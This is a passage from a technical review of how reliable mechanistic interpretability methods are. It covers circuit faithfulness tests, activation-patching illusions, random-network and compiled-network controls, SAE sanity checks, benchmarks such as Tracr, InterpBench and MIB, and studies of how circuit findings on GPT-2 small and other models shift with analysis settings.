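The compiled circuits show that a circuit can pass the tests, but failure can have several causes. The equivalence test ignores the size of a difference, so a circuit fails if it scores even slightly lower than the model on nearly every sentence. The minimality result seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that every component mattered. This is partly because Shi and colleagues remove a connection from an otherwise intact circuit, which can make a backup route look useless. They could also remove about 20% of the connections in the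 Mary and John circuit, and half of those in the circuit for years, with little loss of faithfulness.

Passing the equivalence or independence test is weak evidence, because these tests assume the circuit meets the criterion unless the data show otherwise. With too few sentences, even a bad circuit would pass, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. A stricter test would assume that the circuit and the model differ and require the researcher to disprove it.

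They also ran easier tests against random circuits, and the Mary and John circuit was significantly more faithful than random ones containing 90% of the model's connections. Its heads are clearly not an arbitrary selection, but that is a much weaker claim than saying they are the whole mechanism.

All these tests examine a finished hypothesis, and a researcher may have tried many before finding one that fits. *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, 2026) addresses this with a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate. The researcher first derives a prediction from the proposed mechanism and pre-registers it before generating any test data. The researcher then intervenes at several strengths, with controls, and finally checks whether the claim still holds under new conditions without further tuning.

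Bugaud applied the procedure to Elman networks, which are simple recurrent networks that read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory forward. The blind predictions covered 300 fresh models. At the pre-registered threshold, 97.8% of the positive predictions were right, and they caught 92.0% of the true cases. The proposed mechanism broke in all 393 surgical interventions, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale. Thirteen of 15 candidate hypotheses failed to meet their pre-registered thresholds, which a reader who saw only the successful ones would not know.

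So far the evidence for the procedure comes only from these small recurrent networks, which are far simpler than a language model. The procedure is also designed for claims about a population of networks. A claim about GPT-2 small concerns one set of parameters, so there are no new copies with different parameters on which to test predictions. A researcher could still commit in advance to predictions about new sentences.

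### Patches that create the effect they measure

Every test so far relies on the intervention revealing what the network normally does, but sometimes the intervention creates the effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens when researchers patch a single direction in activation space rather than a whole component. In their toy network, an input x produces three internal values, and the output equals x:

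(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The information travels through h₃. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ could affect the output but is always zero in normal operation. A researcher runs the network on 1, which gives (1, 0, 1), and patches in the value from a run on 5 along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂. The sum of h₁ and h₂ is 1 in the first run and 5 in the second, so the patch raises both by 2. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if the researcher had found where it stores the input, although neither h₁ nor h₂ normally contributes to the output.

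Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction in one layer's MLP so that patching it would reverse the model's information about which name comes first. The patch cut the logit difference by 46.7%, which suggests that the MLP carries this information. But patching the MLP's entire activation, which includes that direction, increased the logit difference by 8%. When they kept only the part of the direction that can affect later layers, the cut shrank to 13.5%.

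They also propose these two comparisons as the remedy, and a genuine direction can pass them. Patching a direction in the residual stream between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers cut the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to make the model favour the wrong name on average. Patching the whole stream cut it by 123.6%, and patching only the readable part of the direction cut it by 127.5%. The direction also closely resembled the one the name movers are most sensitive to.

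Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". They show that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the definition, and they attribute the cases found in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The toy network lends some support to this objection. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the axes of its three internal values makes the supposedly false direction the one that carries the signal, but they reply that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the boundaries between components matter. A claim that a particular MLP stores the order of the names assumes that these boundaries matter, so it should still hold when the whole MLP is patched.

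A related problem is that an intervention can produce activations that the network never produces by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* with activations that all lie within a circle of radius 1. Combining the horizontal coordinate of (1, 0) with the vertical coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the center. They also measured three common techniques, including reconstruction with SAEs, and in each case the altered activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differ from each other.

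Such a departure is harmless if it does not affect the rest of the network. But it can activate a pathway that is normally inactive, as in the toy network, or change behaviour in situations the researcher did not test. An activation that leaves the output unchanged can still undermine a claim about an intermediate layer, though not one about the output.

Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty while training the patch to keep the altered activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this penalty reduced the departure from natural activations without making the patches less accurate. The researchers call it an initial step because it minimises all departures instead of identifying the harmful ones.

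### Compensation after an ablation

The backup name movers seemed to show that a network can repair itself. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, which may have taught GPT-2 small to cope with missing heads. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue instead, in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, that many of the components that appear to step in are counterweights, which oppose the main component all the time, so removing the main component also removes the opposition.

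Suppose one component adds 3 to the logit difference and a second component subtracts 2, for a total of 1. If the second responds in proportion to the first, ablating the first removes both contributions, and the total falls by only 1. Ablation then makes the first component look a third as important as its direct contribution would indicate.

A single ablation cannot distinguish a counterweight from a part that switches on in an emergency. Ahmad and colleagues therefore vary the strength of the intervention, which they call the dose λ. At λ = 1 the main component has its normal value, at −1 it has the value from a matching sentence with the opposite answer, and at 0 it is halfway between. A counterweight's contribution should follow a straight line:

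contribution = constant + γ × λ

Here γ is negative for a counterweight. A part that switches on only after a loss would stay flat and then rise.

They tested this on four language models that had to judge statements true or false. Of the 81 later neurons and directions they examined, 68 responded linearly, with a clear slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at two intermediate doses well. In the circuit for Mary and John, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the pattern, and all seven were counterweights. The researchers had selected parts that visibly promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the share of counterweights may differ elsewhere.

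We should read older ablation results differently because setting a component to zero or to its average changes it by a different amount for each sentence, and researchers don't normally record that amount. They can fix this by measuring the effect at several known sizes of change and reporting the slope of effect against size.

### Translations that fit any algorithm

In causal abstraction, another way to test a mechanism, a researcher proposes an algorithm, finds a mapping between its variables and the network's activations, and checks that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, then under reasonable assumptions any network matches any algorithm. Intuitively, a powerful enough mapping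 could recover the whole input from the activations, run the algorithm itself, and write back activations that give the required output, so even a perfect match would be no evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

Most researchers avoid this by using only linear mappings, because they assume that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space. Sutter and colleagues point out that the definition of causal abstraction does not require linear mappings, and that without this restriction there is no principled way to weigh a mapping's accuracy against its complexity. They propose that the claim include an assumption about how the network encodes information.

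The same caution applies to the four axioms, because there too the researcher chooses the translation between activations and readable values. Palumbo and colleagues used linear translations for the addition model, so the translation itself could do little of the computation attributed to the network. However, this restriction means that a correct explanation will fail if the network encodes some of its variables nonlinearly.

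## Control tests on networks with no learned mechanism or a known one

A flexible enough translation can match an algorithm even to a network with random parameters, which has learned nothing. To find out how often a method makes such mistakes, researchers have to run it on networks where they already know the right answer. Any learned mechanism the method finds in a random network is a false positive. Researchers can also build a network around a mechanism they choose, then count what the method misses and what it wrongly includes.

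### The dead salmon

Checks of this kind go back to 2018, when Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a classifier supposedly relied on. Some maps still looked plausible after the researchers randomised the classifier's parameters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) lists similar findings for probes, SAEs, circuits and causal abstraction.

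Their title refers to a 2009 experiment by Bennett and colleagues, who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. An analysis that was standard at the time found places in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional situations. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 10,000 tests on pure noise give about 500 positive results.

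Méloux and colleagues ran their own version of the dead salmon experiment on BERT, an older language model from Google. They randomised all its parameters, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for signs of whether each review was positive. Some of the activations correlated with the answer at the 5% level, and a probe did better than chance. The correlations are easy to rule out because they would not be significant after a correction for the number of tests. Results that are far better than chance but no better than a random network's are harder to rule out.

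To catch those, they propose running the same method on many randomised copies of the network and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If a probe on the trained network is 80% accurate and 3 of 100 random networks reach 80% or more, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With only 20 random networks, p can still fall below 0.05, since its smallest possible value is 1/21.

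The test was run on three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks for each. Probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. The third kind predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small open language model. Before the first layer, the probe accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to 38%. The trained layers kept it somewhat higher, and the difference was clear by the last layers.

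The sentiment result does not mean that BERT lacks information about sentiment. Words like "awful" carry much of that information, and some of it remains after random layers process the text. Guessing is therefore a reasonable baseline for the claim that the activations contain information, but a claim that the network has learned to compute something also needs a comparison with the random network.

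Other controls keep the trained network and randomise part of the analysis. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which proposes an evidence standard for claims about models' explanations of themselves, includes two. The first is a random direction with the same statistics as typical activations, which shows whether any ordinary direction would have had the same effect. The second is a direction found by repeating the whole fitting procedure with shuffled labels. If this direction also produces the effect, the effect comes from the fitting procedure.

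### Explanations as estimates

Méloux and colleagues consider beating a random network a low bar. They go further and propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, like a curve fitted to data. The researcher states which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure how wrong an answer is. The researcher then reports how much error the best explanation leaves, how uncertain the estimate is, and which other explanations fit equally well.

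The worked example is essentially the film-review network with two identical units, where a circuit with either unit is as faithful as one with both. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves the two single-unit circuits and no reason to choose between them. The researcher can identify the right circuit by setting each unit in turn to 1 on a negative review, because only the circuit with both units predicts the result each time. With the original evidence alone, the researcher should have reported that all three circuits fit.

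One objection is that these failures call for better methods, not for statistics. Méloux and colleagues reply that many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines, are statistical and that researchers introduced them case by case. They exempt exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. They also concede that a researcher can still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation. Their proposal only requires researchers to disclose that choice, so it is partly a disclosure standard, like Lin and Liu's.

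### SAEs on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the random-network check on SAEs. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and trained separate SAEs on several versions of each:

- the normal trained model;
- the model as it was before any training;
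- the trained model with all its parameters replaced by random numbers of similar size;
- the same, but keeping the learned embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input;
- a control in which every token received fresh random noise as its embedding, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

A language model then wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per SAE. To score each explanation, a language model used it to judge whether marks in a text showed where the feature was active. The score is an AUROC, the probability that a correct example ranks above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

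In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, which agrees with earlier work on one-layer transformers. On the common measures of how well an SAE reconstructs activations, the random versions were also much closer to the trained model than to the control.

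The likely reason is that random layers still give each word its own recognisable activations. A feature that responds only to the word "the" is easy to explain, whether or not the network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues found support for this when they measured how many different tokens activated each feature. Features in random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, while features in trained models responded to a wider range in later layers. The SAEs had therefore picked up a difference that the explanation scores did not reflect. A high average score is poor evidence that SAEs have found something real in a trained model, although they may still have done so.

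In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but randomised part of the SAE. One version froze the directions of the features at random values, another froze the patterns that activate the features, and a third let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. These partly random SAEs performed similarly to normal ones on explanation scores (0.87 against 0.90), on finding known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and on targeted edits of the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). However, the rest of each SAE could still learn, so the test doesn't show how an SAE that had learned nothing would score.

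They also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, four SAE designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger artificial test with correlated and hierarchical features and found one SAE design that improved its reconstructions without learning the true features. These tests measure an SAE's error rate directly, but only when the activations are sums of sparse features, which is the assumption behind SAEs.

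Some researchers now run such controls on their own results. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning leaves a detectable trace in a model's activations. The trace was as clear with a random set of features (16.4 standard deviations from the no-effect average) as with a trained SAE (15.9), so the detection did not depend on what the SAE had learned. The paper notes that it tested only one random set and that others might give a different result.

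### Compiling a program into a transformer

A random network can expose only false positives. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, offered a way to test whether a method finds a mechanism that is there. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the parameters of a transformer, with no training involved. It works in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph of operations.
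2. It works out which values each operation can produce.
3. It turns each operation into a piece of a transformer. Operations on a single token become MLPs, and operations that combine tokens become attention heads.
4. It assigns the pieces to layers so that each has its inputs in time.
5. It gives every variable its own place in the residual stream.
6. It writes out the parameters.

One example program computes, at every position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", an MLP first marks each "x" as 1 and every other letter as 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The correct circuit is one MLP and one head, so a method that finds any other circuit is wrong.

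Compiled networks are quite unlike trained ones because most of their parameters are zero and no two variables share space in the residual stream. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a compression of the stream. A compressed network for sorting numbers remained almost perfectly accurate, but its activations no longer matched the original's. It seemed to store each number's target position as a single quantity, whereas the compiled version used a separate slot for every position. Even this light training changed the mechanism enough that the program no longer described it exactly. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement.

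### Training a network to follow a known circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) start from a known circuit and train an ordinary transformer to implement it. They assign each part of the circuit to a part of the transformer. During training, they replace the value of one part with its value from a run on another input, make the same replacement in the circuit, and penalise the transformer if the two outputs differ. An earlier form of this training used only this penalty, and parts of the transformer not assigned to the circuit came to carry out some of the computation. Gupta and colleagues therefore also replace the values of those parts and penalise any change in the output.

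The collection has 86 small transformers, of which 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified version of the circuit for Mary and John. Their parameters are distributed much like those of normally trained networks. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of them to compare methods that search for circuits automatically. One method, ACDC, removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal matters. Another, subnetwork probing, learns which parts it can switch off. The two had performed about equally in earlier comparisons on a few tasks, but ACDC was clearly better at finding the planted circuits (p ≈ 0.0004).

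That ranking is uncertain for two reasons. Subnetwork probing relies on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes, and the gradients in these transformers were very small. Gupta and colleagues suspect that training the transformers until they followed the circuit perfectly caused this. If so, the method did badly because of how the researchers planted the mechanism, and it might do better on a normal network. Whether the planted circuit is the correct answer also depends on the type of ablation. Replacing parts outside the circuit with their average had no effect, but setting some of them to zero did. Gupta and colleagues note that zero ablation is widely thought unreliable, but accept that the planted circuits may not be entirely correct.

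### The MIB benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on larger models too. It covers four tasks: sentences like the one about Mary and John, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Four of its five models are ordinary language models with up to 8 billion parameters, and the fifth contains a planted circuit.

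One part of the benchmark scores methods for finding circuits. Faithfulness here is the share of the behaviour that a circuit C recovers, compared with the full model M and with a model in which everything is ablated (∅):

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference. If it is 3 for the full model, −1 with everything ablated and 2 for the circuit, then f is 3/4. The method must supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. One score, CPR, is the average of f across these sizes, so it is higher for circuits that do the task well. The other, CMD, is the average distance between f and 1. Leaving out negative name movers, for example, can raise CPR but makes the circuit less like the model.

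For the model with the planted circuit, Mueller and colleagues could instead check the connections directly. The AUROC in this table is the probability that a method ranks a true connection above a false one. Both columns are for the Mary and John task.

| Method | AUROC, planted circuit (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 |
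| Fast estimate of patching from gradients | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| More careful gradient estimate | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Tracing similar activations, no intervention | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Patching each connection produced the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small but ranked the planted connections worse than chance. Tracing similar activations showed the opposite pattern. The two results come from different models, and the slow patching method ran on fewer examples, so this is only weak evidence that faithfulness and correctness can diverge. But for the four ordinary models, the benchmark can measure only faithfulness.

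The other part of the benchmark tests how well methods find where a model stores a particular variable. For 17 + 25, a model might store a "carry the one". If researchers replace that variable with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is how often the model gives the predicted answer. In one test on Gemma 2, the variable was the position of the right choice in science questions. Directions trained for the purpose scored 76% on average across layers, a selection of single neurons 63% and a selection of SAE features 54%. The trained directions had an advantage because their training maximised this same score. The neurons had no such advantage over SAE features, which were generally no better than neurons on the other tasks either.

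*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition to improve on these results. Combining several methods helped to find circuits, and nonlinear methods did much better at locating variables. The gain from nonlinear methods is harder to interpret because of what Sutter and colleagues proved about flexible translations. In June 2026, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still named Tracr and MIB as the field's standardised benchmarks. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a shared toolkit released in July, reports several scores separately because they need not agree.

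*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the faithfulness score itself. It swaps some components of known circuits for others, then compares pairs of circuits of equal size. A comparison counts as an error if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score agrees less often with the full model's answers on new prompts. In ten InterpBench models, the error rate between altered circuits was 0.7–16.3% when activations outside the circuit were replaced with activations from other prompts. When they were replaced with zeros, it was far higher, up to 70.2%. In one model, the error rate for comparisons between the planted circuit and altered versions was 71.7% with zeros but only 1.1% with activations from other prompts. A researcher can therefore change which circuit scores higher by changing the ablation. These error rates don't measure how often the score fails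 to find the planted mechanism, because the study judged the better circuit by its answers, which were also obtained by replacing activations.

### From test networks to trained ones

Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that cannot find the circuits in their small models will not give faithful results in the most advanced language models. The small-gradient case weakens this argument, since a method may fail for a reason specific to planted circuits. Success on the small models is even weaker evidence about large ones, because each InterpBench transformer does one task with a few parts, while a language model does very many tasks that share parts.

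Random networks show how often a method finds structure that training did not create, but in a trained network the method is more likely to misdescribe structure that was learned. For example, a unit that detects the word "great" could be mislabeled as a detector of positive reviews, and it would still easily outperform its random counterparts at detecting them. Partly for this reason, researchers disagree about whether a method must pass such controls before its agreement with other methods counts as evidence.

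A naturally trained network has no independent record of its mechanism to check a result against. When Mueller and colleagues looked for the "carry the one" variable, every method performed at chance in Gemma 2 and little better in Llama 3.1. They could not tell whether the methods had missed a variable stored in some nonlinear form or the models add numbers without such a variable.

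## Re-analyses of the same model under different reasonable settings

When nobody knows the right answer, researchers can still repeat an analysis with different settings and see whether the result changes. Every method involves choices that the research question doesn't settle, such as what to replace an ablated component with or how many features to give an SAE. A paper usually reports results for one combination of settings. If another, equally defensible combination leads to a contradictory claim about the same model, readers have no good reason to prefer the paper's claim.

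### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that researchers make when they test a circuit by ablation. These include whether to ablate whole components or single connections between them, which activations to replace them with, and whether to ablate at every position in the sentence. No two of the seven earlier studies it compares made the same choices.

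They then retested the circuit for Mary and John in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had reported a faithfulness of 87% after replacing whole components with their averages. Other combinations of settings gave scores above 100%, where the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, or below 0%, where it favours the wrong name. Ablating connections instead of components raised the score. Using activations from individual prompts instead of averages generally lowered it, and so did ablating at every position. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so the test that best matches their claim ablates all other connections and positions, and it gave a median score well over 100%.

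A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average across sentences before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging first gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they divided first. The scores also varied widely between sentences. The middle half of them spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's difference is close to zero. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

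The choice between components and connections can matter even more in other models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports a test in which Pythia-1.4b gave the right answer about 12% of the time with only a core set of connections left on. Accuracy rose by 85 percentage points when the researchers also left on all the other outgoing connections of the same components.

Some of these differences arise because the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Replacing activations with zeros rather than averages also removes the information that all the sentences share, so a circuit tested with zeros has to include the parts that make the model expect a name.

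Miller and colleagues show that the correct circuit can depend on the ablation, meaning what replaces a connection's activations. Their example is a compiled Tracr program that computes the fraction of letters that are "x". One connection gives the attention head each letter's position. Positions are the same for every input, so replacing the activations with those from another input preserves the information, and the connection seems unnecessary. Replacing them with zeros destroys the information, which makes the connection essential. An earlier comparison had judged three circuit-finding methods against the circuit that is correct for zeros, although the methods used or approximated activations from other inputs. Miller and colleagues judged them against the circuit that is correct for activations from other inputs, and adapted two of them to rank connections. All three then recovered the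 circuit perfectly. A claim that a circuit performs a task is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the ablation.

### Many explanations of one small network

Several explanations can also pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to try every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. A network could do this by checking either for "A or B, but not both" or for "A without B, or B without A".

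They searched for explanations in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They ran each part of the network by itself and found 85 circuits that computed exclusive or perfectly. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND, that fit the neurons' activations. There were 536 ways per circuit on average.
- **Algorithm first.** They took the two algorithms above and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps, so that changing a step and changing the neurons had the same effect. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

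This single network had more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-first explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. This may be relevant to language models, which perform many tasks. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

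These counts depend on fairly weak tests. A circuit passed if it gave the right outputs when run alone. The completeness test that Wang and colleagues used also requires the circuit and the full network to respond alike when the same parts are removed from both, which would probably eliminate many of the 85. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that account for the parts an explanation leaves out. They also point out that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network. It does matter for a claim that the network uses one particular algorithm.

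### Features that depend on dictionary size

An SAE's results depend on how many features the researcher gives it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. They added features from larger SAEs to smaller ones. A feature that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that made it worse duplicated information the smaller SAE already represented. Features with no close match in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction. This was the case for 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, including one for the phrase "make sure".

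Larger SAEs also combine concepts. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could have six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one could have nine features, one for each combination, and use only one for the same square. Training favours the second solution because it keeps fewer features active.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the feature directions of a large one. The new SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. These breakdowns are only approximate, accounting for 55% of the variation in the feature directions.

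A statement like "the model has a feature for Einstein" can therefore be true with one SAE and false with another. One SAE may describe the same activations in finer detail, so the two do not necessarily contradict each other. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. That is sensible when SAEs are used as tools, but a researcher who claims that the feature is a basic unit of the model should show that it appears at other sizes too. The study covered two language models and did not include the largest SAEs.

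### Circuits from resampled data

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can rerun a search on slightly different data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit in each. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 56%, compared with 80% when they reworded the prompts instead of resampling them.

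Changing the search settings sometimes produced circuits with almost no overlap. On the task of choosing a later year, two versions of the same search in Llama found circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared only three. Each circuit's answer differed from the full model's on about 20% of prompts, so neither was clearly better. On the Mary and John task, one pair of circuits shared a single connection, but this is less surprising because each circuit's answer differed from the full model's on at least 69% of prompts.

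Such results can mean that several circuits are equally valid or that the search is noisy. The searches used fast, gradient-based estimates of patching. With exact patching in GPT-2 small, the effect of a connection varied between prompts by about half its average size. With the fast estimates, it often varied by more than its average size. Better estimates could reduce this noise. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, attribute most of the estimation error to nonlinear responses in later parts of the network, and their correction cut this error by up to 82% in a model with 8 billion parameters. Such corrections would not help if several circuits are equally valid.

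Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose that researchers call a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 80% across at least 100 resampled datasets.

### Mahale's 15,840 analyses

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how they work. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and the same software would file the same account. The test case was again GPT-2 small and the Mary and John task. Mahale varied seven choices, taking every option from a published implementation:

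1. how to estimate the importance of each connection;
2. how to ablate;
3. which altered sentences supply the replacement activations;
4. which metric to judge the circuit by;
5. what threshold to apply to that metric, which determines the circuit's size;
6. which version of the prompts to use;
7. which random seed selects the prompts.

The pre-registered plan had 18,480 combinations, but one way of estimating importance crashed every time, leaving 15,840. The threshold rule yielded no acceptable circuit in 8,279 of these and one circuit in each of the other 7,561. A fixed program turned each circuit into one of nine standard statements about where in the model it mainly lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed).

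Mahale's main measure is the flip rate, the probability that two analyses chosen at random produce different statements. If N is the number of analyses and n is the number that produce a given statement, then

flip rate = 1 − (sum of n(n − 1) over all statements) / (N(N − 1))

The modal share is the fraction of analyses that produce the most common statement. Mahale calls a statement "filable" at tolerance α if

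modal share ≥ 1 − α

Suppose eight of ten analyses locate the behaviour in early layers and two in late layers. The modal share is 80%, so the statement can be filed at a tolerance of 0.2 but not at 0.1. It passes at 0.2 even though the flip rate, the share of pairs of analyses that disagree, is 1 − (8 × 7 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9), or 36%.

In the real data, the most common statement placed a distributed circuit in early layers. Its share was 41.1%, far below the 80% required at the loosest tolerance Mahale considered. The next most common, at 28.5%, placed a sparse circuit in late layers. The table shows how the flip rate changed when Mahale held some choices fixed or left circuit size out of the statement.

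| Comparison | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All analyses | 73.2% |
| Same random seed | 73.1% |
| Same ablation | 70.1% |
| Same metric | 59.4% |
| Size left out of the statement | 57.3% |
| Size left out, circuits of equal size | 27.1% |
| Size left out, random circuits of equal size | 38.2% |

Much of the disagreement therefore came from differences in circuit size. At equal size, the circuits the search found were more consistent than random ones, so they contain information about the model. Mahale still considers 27.1% too high, since the pre-registered limit was 20%. This figure also averages over very different cases. When Mahale compared full statements for circuits of equal size, 34% to 58% of pairs disagreed at sizes from 10 to 2,000 connections. None disagreed at 5,000 or 10,000 connections, probably because circuits that large include parts of nearly the whole model.

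Size also affects Mahale's finding that the median pair of circuits had only 4% of their connections in common. A circuit with 10 connections and one with 10,000 can have at most 0.1% in common, and such pairs make up 18% of the total.

The study has one author and covers one model and one task. Discarding analyses also skewed the sample. Nearly all the circuits from one metric, which favors circuits whose removal does the most damage, were kept, so they made up 52% of the final set instead of the planned 25%. A different mix would have changed the study's percentages. Mahale has pre-registered a replication on Pythia-160m, a model from another family, but does not appear to have published results as of early December 2026.

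### Whether different circuits compute the same thing

A possible objection is that the circuits contain different connections but work the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* supports this with 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The task was to copy a word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt, and the researchers varied how common the words were. In the largest model, even circuits for equally common words overlapped by only 39% on average. But circuits from repeated searches worked almost equally well on each other's prompts. Connections that appeared for at least three of the five sets of words recovered nearly all of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

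The researchers also copied activations between prompts with rare and common words. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. To check that their methods could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to answer either by copying or from memory. Circuits for the two routes overlapped much less, and the connections specific to one route did not help with the other.

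Mahale replies that the GPT-2 circuits are not interchangeable. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, almost exactly the rate expected by chance given how often each was right. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because a third of the circuits have only ten connections. Circuits of that size were right on about half the prompts, so many of them may not perform the task. The objection applies to circuits that do perform it. Mahale's most accurate circuits were right about 95% of the time and agreed on about 92% of prompts. A low kappa for these circuits shows only that their few mistakes fall on different prompts.

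The Pythia circuits agreed on 78–93% of prompts, but circuits with unrelated errors would agree on about 79–92% at the same levels of accuracy, so this agreement is not strong evidence for a shared mechanism either. The exchanged activations are better evidence, though they come from another task and other models. The Pythia study mainly varied the prompts, whereas Mahale mainly varied the method.

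Even if all of Mahale's accurate circuits computed the same thing, "early layers" and "late layers" would still be contradictory answers about where the model computes it. The objection can hold for claims about which computation the model performs, but not for claims about its location that change with the settings.

### Repeating a method and adding another

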